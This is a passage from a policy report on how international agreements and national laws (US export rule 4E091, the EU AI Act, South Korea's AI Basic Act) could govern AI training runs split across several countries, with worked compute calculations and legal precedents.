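| Covenant-72B | Up to 20 contributors at once, at least 70 in all | 72 billion, 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% on MMLU |
| Consilience | Approved contributors over the internet | 40 billion, 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% on MMLU |
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 groups of chips, 112 H100s | 10 billion, 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% on MMLU |
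| Pluralis-8B | 330 contributed computers, mostly with consumer chips | 8.6 billion, 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Close to a conventional run in training error |
| Google's multi-region test | Four US regions | 12 billion, tokens not stated | Not estimated | Over 20 times faster than conventional synchronization on the same kind of links |

Lidin and colleagues compare Covenant-72B with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model of similar size, trained conventionally on almost twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored slightly higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%, where guessing gives 25%), and lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6% against 84.3%). The data and training recipes differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training over the internet. It still shows that such a run can produce a competent model, though one well behind the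 best models of 2026.

These runs are small by commercial standards. The single-site run in the worked case uses about 125 times as much computing as Covenant-72B, and the multi-site runs of OpenAI and Google were probably far larger than anything in the table. So for the next few years, a split run large enough to matter under an agreement is more likely to come from one company with several data centers than from volunteers. But Covenant-72B already used almost half of the 10^24 FLOP that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows, and about eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 did in 2024.

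### Four possible locations

Suppose the three sites in the worked case are in States H1, H2 and H3, and only H3 is a party to the agreement. The agreement could treat the run as taking place in every state that hosts a part of it, in the coordinator's state, in the state with the largest share, or in the state where the system merges the parts.

If the run takes place in every host state, H3 must stop its part. General international law permits this because, under *Lotus*, a state may regulate a whole incident when one of its elements happens in that state's territory. H3 would not need to wait for the other hosts or work out who is in charge. But it can switch off only its own third of the chips.

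With conventional synchronization, losing a third of the chips would halt the run until the engineers reorganized it. A run using Decoupled DiLoCo would continue at the remaining sites. If H3 shut down its site on day 30, the other two could finish on day 120 instead of day 90, assuming they maintained their speed and nobody replaced the missing chips. One host state's order is therefore less effective against a split run, and cooperation from the other hosts matters more.

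The coordinator's state could reach the whole run with one order. In distributed training the coordinator is normally the developer, so this answer amounts to the developer rule and has the same gap, which is that D has not joined. The answer is harder to apply to a decentralized run. An order to close the gatekeeper of Pluralis-8B would keep new computers out, but those already in the run might continue without it. They would probably not last long, because computers left 607 times during the 40-day run, about 15 times a day, and the project depended on others joining.

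The largest share is a poor test of which state is responsible. In this example the three shares are equal. In other runs they change from week to week, because new methods let a developer add chips when they are free and release them later. In one experiment, Google varied the number of separate groups of chips between 4 and 16 during a single run. When shares shift, nobody could say for certain which state was responsible until the run was over. The test would also excuse a member that hosted 30% of a banned run because another state hosted 40%.

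There is a stronger case for locating the run where merging happens, because without regular merges the sites would be training separate models. Whoever controls this step can therefore end the joint run. In Google's design, a central program called the syncer does the merging. But it runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips, so its location is weak evidence of where the computing happens, and Google divides it into as many parts as there are groups of chips. Covenant-72B has no central place of merging. Each contributor downloads the chosen updates and merges them on its own machines, so up to 20 places would qualify at once.

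Making every host responsible is the most practical of the four options, provided that each host judges its part by the size of the whole run. Giving the coordinator's state a duty as well would be useful, but it should not replace the hosts' duty.

### Two patent cases about systems that cross borders

Patent courts have faced a similar problem, because a patent is valid only in the country that grants it, while a computer system can span several. Research in Motion, the Canadian maker of the BlackBerry, sent its American customers' emails through a relay in Canada. NTP, which held American patents on wireless email, sued. Research in Motion argued that a system with an essential part in Canada was not in use "within the United States".

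In *NTP v. Research in Motion* (2005), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that people use a system where they control it as a whole and benefit from it. BlackBerry customers did both in the United States, so the relay's location in Canada was no defense. The court held that a method, however, is used within the United States only if every step takes place there. Because one step took place in Canada, the customers' use did not infringe NTP's patents on methods.

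The English Court of Appeal had decided *Menashe v. William Hill* three years earlier. William Hill, a British bookmaker, ran an online casino from a computer outside the United Kingdom and supplied British gamblers with the software to connect to it. Menashe held a patent on a gaming system that included both the central computer and the gambler's terminal. The court held that a gambler in the United Kingdom used the whole system there, and that the location of the central computer made no difference to the gambler.

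If a split training run is like a system, then under these cases it takes place in D, because the engineers control all three sites from D and the developer receives the finished model there. The run would not take place in H1, H2 or H3, although all the training computation happens in those states.

If the run is like a method, it takes place in no state under the American rule, because some steps happen in each host state and others in D. An agreement that forbids "conducting a training run" on a member's territory sounds more like a rule about a method, since it prohibits an activity. A court or a reluctant government could argue that nobody conducts a run in H3 when two thirds of it happens elsewhere. Drafters can prevent this argument by forbidding a run that takes place "wholly or partly" on a member's territory.

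Patent law gives limited guidance on split runs. Each court had to decide only whether its own country's patent applied, not which single state was responsible. Courts have a reason to read patents narrowly, because inventors can apply for protection in other countries. Limits on training need not be read as narrowly, because two members can ban the same run without conflict.

### Four ways to count

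A smaller run might use 4 × 10^23 FLOP at each of three sites. At the speed assumed in the worked case, each site would need about 130 H100s for 90 days. The total would be 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, 20% above a limit of 10^24.

Counting per site gives three amounts, each below the limit. Counting per provider gives 1.2 × 10^24 if one company runs all three sites, but only 4 × 10^23 per company if three separate companies run one each. Counting per developer adds up everything one customer trains, whichever providers it uses. Counting per run adds up all the computing that goes into the same model, whoever does it.

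The best way to compare these rules is to change the facts:

| Situation, with 4 × 10^23 FLOP at each of three sites | Per site | Per provider | Per developer | Per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one developer, one provider | Below | Above | Above | Above |
| One model, one developer, three providers | Below | Below | Above | Above |
| One model, three contributors with their own chips | Below | Below | Below | Above |
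| Three unrelated models, one developer, one provider | Below | Above | Above | Below |

Only counting by run gives the right answer in all four rows. The last row matters for honest developers, because counting by provider or by developer would treat three permitted models as one banned model. Splitting a run can weaken any threshold that officials apply to only part of the computing.

The counting method matters much less when a run is far above the limit. In the three-site version of the worked case, each site performs 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the banned amount, so H3 could recognize the violation from its own site alone. If it counted only that site, the total would pass 10^24 FLOP after about 105 hours instead of 35.

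A count per run still needs a rule for computing that produces unused updates. On average, 24.4 contributors were submitting updates to Covenant-72B at any time, but the validator used updates from only 16.9 of them. If all contributors did about the same amount of computing, the total was closer to 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP than to 4.8 × 10^23. An inspector who counts chip-hours would get the higher figure, while a developer who counts only the text that shaped the model would get the lower one. The higher figure is easier to check, so an agreement should probably use it and set its limit accordingly.

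### Three texts that add computers together

**"Linked data centers" in the US rule.** Section 744.24, the US control on renting chips to customers from China and certain other countries, applies its threshold of 12 million TPP to a single data center or to several linked ones. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers count as linked if a network connection, even a purely digital one, lets them pool resources, spread work among themselves and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate as one.

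WhiteFibre's two sites probably meet this definition, since customers use them as one cluster. Google's method is harder to classify. Its groups of chips replicate data in one sense, because each trains a copy of the same model. But they share no AI chips and normally communicate only with the syncer, not directly with one another. If a facility must meet all three parts of the definition, a lawyer could argue that these sites are not linked. The rule's purpose favors the opposite reading, because the Bureau of Industry and Security wants to restrict the use of American chips to train advanced models. The agency could settle the point after the public comment period by adding that data centers are linked whenever they train the same model.

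It is also unclear whether the sites of two unrelated companies can be linked. Morrison Foerster addresses its advice to operators with several sites, which suggests that the main concern is a single operator's network.

Even a broad definition of linked sites would not turn the rule into a limit on training runs, because TPP measures the chips' speed, not the total computation they perform. The three 130-H100 sites together have 6.2 million TPP, which is below the threshold whether or not they are linked, although their run exceeds 10^24 FLOP. In the larger example, each site has over 100 million TPP and exceeds the threshold on its own.

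In their 2025 draft agreement, Scher and colleagues define a covered cluster as one with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to perform work together.

The figure of 25 gigabits per second reflects conventional training. Google's four-region test used links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, so this part of the definition would probably not have made the regions one cluster, but the wording about performing work together would have. That wording is less precise than a number, but it describes what matters in a split run, so negotiators should keep it even if they want a purely technical definition.

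The definition decides which chips members must put under monitoring, not whether a run is too large. In most split runs, a site qualifies on its own. The sites with 130 H100s are far above the threshold of 16, and each contributor to Covenant-72B needed at least eight B200 chips, equal to about 18 H100s. The draft also requires approval for runs well below the size it bans, so a part of 4 × 10^23 FLOP would need approval even if a member wrongly counted it as a separate run. The approving officials would have three applications to compare if all three hosts were members, but only one application in the example where only H3 is a member.

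**Cumulative compute in the EU.** The EU AI Act applies its threshold of 10^25 FLOP to "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training", where "its" refers to the model. This is in effect a count per run, regardless of how many sites, providers or countries are involved. It also includes other work intended to improve the model before release, such as generating synthetic training data and later fine-tuning.

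The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let companies estimate the total from their hardware, using the formula in the worked case. A company with three sites can estimate each one and add the results. The guidelines accept an error of up to 30%, which is tolerable for a reporting duty but awkward for a ban, because the true total behind a reported 1.2 × 10^24 could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^24, on either side of the limit. An agreement would have to state whose estimate counts, or require developers to stay below the limit by at least the margin of error.

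Under the guidelines, if a consortium develops a model, its coordinator will usually have the duties. This works for Pluralis-8B, which a company organized, but less well for a project with no coordinator.

Of the three texts, the European one best defines what to count. However, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU relies on figures that companies report about themselves and has no independent technical means of checking them. The draft agreement is stronger on verification because it puts inspectors at the sites. An agreement could combine the two approaches by counting per model and checking the count against records from each cluster.

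### What members would have to share

No provider's records are enough for this check. As Ansari notes, billing and usage data cover one provider at a time and leave out machines that a developer owns. To add up a run across borders, members would need at least four kinds of information:

- **A declaration of the run.** Before training starts, the developer names every site and provider and states the planned total. The run receives an identification number that each provider must record.
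- **The computing at each site.** The provider reports the type and number of chips, the hours, the utilization and the number format.
- **The customer's identity.** This includes the ultimate parent, so that officials can recognize two subsidiaries of one developer.
- **The other sites involved.** The provider reports which outside clusters take part in the job, and officials compare this with the declaration.

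The agreement's technical body could collect these records and add them up. It would not need the weights, the code or the training data, which should make companies and governments somewhat more willing to take part. The records would still reveal how much each developer is training and where, so rivals would want strict limits on who sees them.

The reports also have to be frequent. In the example with three sites that each perform 4 × 10^23 FLOP, the run passes the limit on day 75. With monthly reports, the technical body would see a total of 8 × 10^23 on day 60 and 1.2 × 10^24 on day 90, when the model is finished. Weekly reports would reveal the excess within days. For a run the size of the worked case, even daily reports would be too slow, so the members would have to rely on the declaration.

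Meters built into the chips could eventually make the figures more reliable. Ansari cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread. A meter can count a chip's operations, but officials would still have to establish which model those operations helped to train.

If H1 and H2 stay outside the agreement, they have no duty to send any records. H3 then sees only 4 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the ban's threshold. It can partly close this gap by placing the burden of proof on the developer, so that no cluster in H3 may train part of a model unless the developer documents the total compute used at all sites, including those abroad. The US affiliates rule treats missing information about a customer's owners similarly.

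The provider in H3 would have to refuse a developer that could not supply this evidence. The developer could still train at the other two sites, but the run would take 135 days instead of 90 if each site ran at the same speed as before.

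## The destination of the trained weights

A training run produces a single set of weights, however many sites it uses, and the developer usually wants to move them somewhere else. An agreement could therefore control the finished model, much as states control sensitive exports. The control would apply when the weights crossed a border, wherever the developer trained them, and the legal result would depend on their destination. If ByteDance trained a model in Norway, the decisive step would be sending it to Beijing. In the worked case, it would be the download from H to D.

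The United States adopted such a control in January 2025 and repealed it in November 2026 without ever enforcing it. The text is still useful because it specifies which models to cover and what counts as moving one.

### Classification 4E091

US export rules give each kind of controlled item a number. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created number 4E091 for the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 operations or more. Sending such weights to any country required a licence, unless an exception applied.

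The rule's example counts six operations per parameter for each token, as does the rule of thumb used for Covenant-72B. Two process the token and four work out the corrections to the weights. At that rate, a model with 1 trillion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The total included later fine-tuning but not collecting and sorting the data.

BIS excluded weaker models because they were already stored around the world and foreign companies offered them too. It also excluded published weights of any size. At the time, it knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks.

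The licensing policy depended on where the recipient was headquartered. The rule listed 19 favored destinations: the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and 12 European countries. A company headquartered in one of them could generally receive the weights without a license. BIS would normally refuse applications for companies headquartered elsewhere.

The control also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on advanced chips subject to US export law. To reach them, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule, which already covered the chips themselves. It treated the data center as a factory, the chips as its major components, and the weights as its product. The weights stayed subject to US law even after further training on other chips. In the worked case, Nvidia's design of the chips would have been the only basis on which the United States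 could have claimed authority over a file that a company from D made in H. This claim is even harder to defend under international law than the claim over the chips, which are American designs.

When a foreign customer trained a model in an American data center, no weights crossed a border during the run. BIS addressed this case separately with a "red flag", a warning sign that a seller must not ignore. If the customer or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the 19 destinations, the cloud provider had to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the warning risked having "aided and abetted" an illegal export.

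Companies from the favored destinations could also store weights in most other countries, but only in secure facilities. The conditions included:

- a yearly security audit by an accredited outside firm;
- no windows in the server core, and either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response;
- background checks on staff with unescorted access;
- separate storage devices that hold no other organization's data;
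- a limit on how fast data can leave through each connection to the weights.

If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the facility had to restrict that connection to a narrow interface, such as one for answering queries. Extracting 5.6 terabytes, the size estimated earlier for Kimi K3, within six months takes only about 2.8 megabits per second.

### The repeal and the arguments

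Companies had until May 15, 2025 to start complying with most of the rule. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) noted that the text still stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule of November 19, 2026, which created section 744.24 on rented chips, finally removed 4E091.

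The repeal is weak evidence against controlling weights. Morrison Foerster says the May 2025 announcement came amid protests from industry and US allies, but those protests were against the AI Diffusion Rule as a whole, which also rationed chips for most of the world. No company had to comply with 4E091 long enough to show whether it worked. The Commerce Secretary's letter to Anthropic about Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also shows that the United States has not given up on controlling models.

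The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the control by arguing that weights are the hardest part of a model to replace. A rival can often find the architecture in published papers or reverse-engineer it, but it needs thousands of advanced chips for months to produce its own weights. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove safeguards against dangerous uses more easily than a customer who only sends questions. The Bureau's strongest argument for requiring approval before the first transfer is that a single leak may be permanent, because the recipient can copy the file and pass it on.

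The main practical objection is that foreign developers can supply similar models. BIS accepted this objection for models below the frontier, and it applies to more models as foreign developers catch up. Enforcement is also difficult because a customs officer cannot inspect an encrypted download.

Licensing the export of weights also faces a constitutional objection in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. In *Bernstein* (1999), which raised a similar question, a panel of federal appeals judges held that licensing the export of encryption source code unlawfully restrained speech. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing, and the government loosened its rules. The case for protecting weights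 seems weaker, because people read source code to learn from it and nobody can do that with a trillion numbers. The objection would matter most if a government tried to stop a developer from publishing its model, and less for a private transfer between two companies.

### China's controls on AI technology

China controls AI exports by type of technology. Its catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports has included several AI entries since August 2020, among them recommendation algorithms that use personal data and certain speech technologies. These entries contain no FLOP threshold. To export a restricted technology, a company needs the commerce authorities' approval before it starts serious negotiations and a licence after it signs the contract. "Export" covers transfers out of China through trade, investment or technical cooperation, so it can include selling a company or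 sending know-how to a partner, as well as selling a program.

The Manus case left it unclear how far these rules apply to AI companies, because the authorities have not publicly found that the rules covered the company's sale to Meta. China has let DeepSeek publish the weights of DeepSeek-V3, so it evidently does not treat every advanced language model as a restricted export.

The Chinese approach could apply earlier in a rented run than 4E091 did. If D had similar rules, its developer might need a licence to send training code to a subsidiary abroad, which it has to do before the run begins. The finished weights would come back to D as an import, which an export rule does not restrict. The developer could argue that uploading its own code to a rented machine transfers nothing to anyone, so D would have to cover such uploads explicitly.

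### Downloads, logins and queries

A download from one country to another is the clearest case of an export. US law treats an electronic transmission like a shipment, and the judge in the *Getty* case accepted that an intangible model could in principle be an imported article.

Under general US export rules, sending technology abroad with strong end-to-end encryption is not an export if the sender meets certain conditions, one of which rules out storage in Russia or an arms-embargoed country. Giving someone abroad the key can still require a licence. The rule makes sense for ordinary company backups, but it would let a developer place encrypted copies of a model in several countries and release the key after a shutdown. An agreement should therefore count sending an encrypted copy abroad as an export, even if no one can read it yet.

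A login is harder to classify because an engineer in D can start a run in H, watch its progress and correct errors without any weights leaving the cluster. If the engineer opens or copies the weights file, however, the weights reach D. Under US law, even revealing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Because many AI developers employ foreign staff, 4E091 made an exception for permanent employees of companies from the 19 favored destinations.

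For an agreement, permission to copy the weights matters more than the ability to log in. An engineer with that permission can send the weights home at any time, and officials might learn of it only from the provider's logs. Members could require a developer to get a licence before granting the permission to anyone abroad. The developer could still let other engineers manage the run through accounts that cannot read the weights.

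When a provider answers queries from abroad, it sends out text or images but not the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose not to restrict this, so that customers everywhere could use advanced models while the weights stayed in secure locations. A provider can also cut off a customer who misuses a model, but it cannot take back a copy of the weights. The letter to Anthropic has since made it less certain how US law treats online access.

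An export rule may never apply if the weights stay in the host state. The developer in the worked case could keep its model in H and serve customers in D and elsewhere from there. 4E091 also covered transfers within a country, so handing the weights to another company in H might have required a licence, but a developer that kept the weights for its own use would have needed none. A control on the destination would then mainly encourage developers to run their models where they trained them, and H would earn rent from the finished model as well as from the training.

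### Published and imitated models

Once a developer publishes its weights, anyone can download them, and no state can track all the copies. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are probably a better chokepoint than weights, because running a large model for many users still takes a lot of hardware.

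Under 4E091, publishing a model also exempted other companies' models. A closed model was exempt if training it took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed model trained with fewer became free to export. This was sensible for a rule meant to keep capabilities from rivals, since they could already get a better model for free. But it would be a serious flaw in an agreement to limit training, because one developer in a non-member state could raise the limit for everyone by publishing its model.

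Imitation, usually called distillation, is a less noticeable way around the control. A developer sends many questions to an existing model, records the answers and trains a new model to produce similar ones. The new model may well be weaker than the original, but the developer does not need the original's weights.

BIS anticipated this. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If the older model's weights were unpublished, it also had to add the operations that had trained the older model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, a fifth of which are answers from a closed model trained with 10^26 operations. The developer's own run takes

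6 × 7 × 10^10 × 10^12 ≈ 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP

This is less than half the amount that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans. Under 4E091, the total would have been just over 10^26, and the imitation, like the original, would have needed a licence.

The idea is good but hard to enforce. A company that only buys answers from a closed model usually does not know how much computing went into the model. An official would have to prove which part of a huge training text came from that model. The rule also counted only unpublished data, so a developer could try to avoid it by publishing the answers online first.

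### Why the control comes too late to prevent a run

A developer needs a licence to export weights only once the weights exist, and by then it has finished the run that the agreement was supposed to prevent. Refusing the licence may keep the model out of D, but the model still exists in H, where the developer can use it, H's government can seize it, and a thief can copy it. The prospect of refusal might deter some developers from starting the run, but not those content to keep their model in H.

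A high threshold also leaves interim copies of the weights uncontrolled. If the developer in the worked case trained on 8-bit numbers, its run would reach 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days and pass 10^26 on day 75. It could download the copy from day 74 without a licence under 4E091 and finish the last 16 days on a similar cluster in D. The finished weights would then be produced in D and would not need to be exported. An agreement that relied on this control would have to cover partly trained weights as soon as the developer declared a run above the threshold.

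Besides controlling what crossed the border, the AI Diffusion Rule offered data center companies easier access to chips if they accepted certain conditions. One condition required them to get permission before training a 4E091 model outside the 19 favored destinations, or before renting out computing to customers headquartered outside those destinations to train one. It used the 4E091 classification to define which training runs needed permission, and the duty applied before a run began. This condition is a better model for an agreement than the export licence.

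Controlling the weights could still limit the damage when prevention fails. A member that discovers a banned run could order its provider to block outgoing transfers and either preserve the existing copies as evidence or delete them. The provider would have to limit the connection's speed in advance, because a fast connection can transmit the whole model before an official can respond. This limit should be tolerable during training, when a cluster needs to send very little data out. If the limit made transferring the full weights take six months, the member would have weeks to react even if the developer compressed them.

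### The worked case under the destination rule

The run uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 60 times the amount that the draft agreement bans but still below the old American threshold, so the developer could have sent the finished weights to D, or anywhere else, without a licence under 4E091. Fairly small changes to the case would change this answer. The table assumes that D is not among the 19 favored destinations and that matching the best published model would take fewer than 10^26 operations.

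| Variation on the worked case | Operations counted | Licence needed under 4E091 to send the weights to D? |
|---|---|---|
| As described, with 16-bit numbers | 6 × 10^25 | No |
| 8-bit numbers on the same chips | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The developer starts from a published model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| A quarter of the training uses unpublished answers from a closed model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations | At least 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
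| 8-bit numbers, but the developer publishes the weights | 1.2 × 10^26 | No |

The third row needs a licence because the exemption for models derived from published ones allowed only 2.5 × 10^25 additional operations or 25% of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.

Even if an agreement lowered the threshold to 10^24 FLOP, the weights would still travel from H to D, neither of which is a member. They would not cross a member's border until the developer brought the model to M. If the United States were a member, it could claim authority over the weights because they were trained on American chips, but the developer would already have its model and might not need more American chips soon. P can order its provider to block the download, but it could have used the same authority to stop the run 90 days earlier.

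## The market where the model is sold

The weights first cross a member's border when the developer brings its model to M. An agreement could treat this as decisive and apply M's law to every model sold in M, wherever the developer trained it. If ByteDance trained a model in Norway and sold it in Germany, the training run would have to comply with German and EU law. Under this rule, M would be responsible for the run in the worked case.

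Ordinary product law works in much the same way. A country that imports toys can require safe paint without claiming authority over the factory. M also has a firm legal basis, because it regulates a sale on its own territory.

### What brings a model under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the best-known law of this kind. Under Article 2(1)(a), reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), it applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, regardless of where the company is based or where the chips are located. (The Act calls this company the "provider", but this report uses "developer".) A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay.

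Article 2(1)(c) reaches further, but only for AI systems, the finished products that contain a model. It covers a foreign company if someone uses its system's output in the EU. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) gives the example of a European lender relying on a credit score that a company calculated in Lagos. The paper adds that it is still unclear when an output counts as "used" in the EU.

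The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The run in the worked case uses six times that amount. Its developer would have to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft, but the Act would not forbid the run or cap its size. An agreement to limit training would need a stricter consequence, such as barring the model from sale.

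### Duties that begin before the sale

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer in the worked case would know this when it signed the rental contract. If it instead counted from when the chips passed the threshold, on day 15, the notice would be due on day 29. By then the run would have used about 20 times the amount of compute that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans.

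Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) points out that developers of covered models must nevertheless manage systemic risks throughout the model's life, including before release. The provisions are consistent if the early duties are conditions for a later sale. On that reading, a developer has to comply during training only if it plans to sell the model in the EU. If a developer without such plans later changes its mind, the Commission could presumably object to the missing notification, but only after the model exists.

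*Article 54* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also requires a foreign developer to appoint an authorized representative in the EU before the first sale. The representative keeps the technical documents and answers officials' questions. This gives the EU a contact within its jurisdiction, though the representative knows only what the developer has shared.

### Enforcement since August 2026

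The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. The office can demand documents, test a model, require changes to it, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that developers can be fined just for not answering a request for information.

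For a developer with a turnover of $3 billion, a 3% fine would be $90 million, slightly more than the estimated $86 million rent for the cluster in the worked case. A new company without sales would risk only €15 million, roughly a fifth of the rent. For large developers, losing their European customers would probably be worse than the fine.

The AI Office has started enforcing the AI Act gently. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the Office's first tool, with formal powers for cases that talks do not settle. The Office does not appear to have announced a fine or recall for a general-purpose model by early December 2026. When the Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 into sexualized images made with X's Grok tool, it used the Digital Services Act instead of the AI Act, as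 Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so it is too early to judge the AI Act by its penalties.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It left the dates and duties for developers of general-purpose models unchanged, except for how the Commission assesses codes of practice. It also gave the AI Office new powers to inspect companies behind certain AI systems, but officials may enter only premises "located in the Union". The EU has not claimed a right to inspect a data center in H, which is what one would expect from *Lotus*.

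### Copyright and training abroad

The Act comes closest to regulating a foreign training run in its copyright provisions. A developer must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including copyright owners' opt-outs from data mining. According to the European Commission's *Recital 106*, this duty applies "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training took place. The law firm Freshfields thinks the aim was to prevent a "race to the bottom", in which developers train wherever copyright is weakest. By contrast, Getty dropped its claim in London because of where the training took place.

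In practice the provision is weaker than it sounds. A recital is part of a law's preamble and helps to interpret its articles, but does not create a duty by itself. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* notes that the duty that applies abroad is the duty to have a policy. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 108*, the AI Office checks that the policy exists but does not assess the training data work by work. Copyright owners cannot inspect the data either, as Kochetkov observes in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), and normally have only the developer's published summary. The provision is also in tension with copyright law, which is still territorial, as MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) describes.

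The European Parliament wants to go further. On March 10, 2026, it adopted a resolution by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to Lacourt's *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI* (2026). The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) states that EU copyright rules need to apply to every AI company offering products or services in the EU, wherever it trained its models. If this became law, a company that trained a model abroad in breach of those rules could not lawfully sell it in the EU. Parliament also wants developers to list every protected work they used. If a developer failed to, courts could presume it had used the work in question unless it proved otherwise.

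The resolution is not binding. It asks the Commission to propose legislation, which the Commission may decline to do (Eunews, 2026). In its reply, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the Commission said it was reviewing the EU's copyright directive and would consider adjustments, but promised nothing specific on models trained abroad.

If the EU bars a model because of how its developer made it, the bar is open to objection under world trade law. It could exclude one of two models that behave identically, perhaps because the developer relied on copying that was legal where it took place. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised in many service sectors not to shut out foreign suppliers or treat them worse than their own.

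WTO rulings leave some room for such rules. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body considered an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles. It accepted that a state could in principle set conditions on how foreigners produce their goods, but found that the United States had discriminated between exporters. A revised version of the ban survived a second challenge in 2001. In 2005, the Appellate Body faulted American restrictions on foreign online gambling, partly because US law seemed to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races.

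M should therefore apply the same limit to its own developers, as the agreement would require anyway. It could also invoke the exception for measures necessary to protect human life. That argument seems stronger for a limit meant to prevent a catastrophe than for a copyright rule. M would still have to show that the danger is real and that a milder measure would not be enough.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

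South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, similarly covers acts abroad that affect the Korean market or users in Korea, an example of jurisdiction based on effects. Foreign companies with no office in Korea must appoint a local representative if they exceed certain sales or user thresholds.

The Act's safety duties for very large models start at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold. The run in the worked case could reach that only with 8-bit numbers. A company that ignores an order to correct a violation faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), which is negligible for a developer that can spend $86 million on a training run. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

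### Models that never go on sale

A company can profit from a model without selling it, for instance by using it to write software or help develop the next model. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo also cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that companies' best internal models are on average about two months ahead of their public ones.

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers such internal use. On a narrow reading, Article 2(1)(a) covers a model only once the developer places it on the market. The provision uses "putting into service", which includes a company's own use in the EU, only for AI systems. Recital 97 also exempts developers from the model duties when they use their own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

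The broad reading relies on another part of Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A model has to be part of some system, such as a coding agent, to do much useful work, so this reading would exempt few internal models. Pistillo adds that the narrow reading could have the odd result that the Act covers companies' weaker internal systems but not their most capable models.

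Article 2(6) exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo would keep this exemption narrow. He borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law between controlled experiments and product development. He suggests that a small model built to study deception could be exempt, while one that improves the company's next product would not. He concedes that the boundary is unclear, since a new training method can be both a scientific result and the basis of a product.

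The broad reading fits the Act's concern with systemic risk better, but it would not help M much. It requires some link to the EU, such as staff who use the system or receive its output there, and the developer in the worked case can avoid such a link by keeping its model and all its engineers in D. Even where the broad reading applies, it covers the model only once the company starts using it, after training is over.

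A model reserved for D's government is even harder to regulate through market rules. Nobody places it on the European market, and the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An agreement could drop that exclusion, but M would still have no sale to forbid. This is a serious gap, because members may worry more about a rival's military model than about any chatbot.

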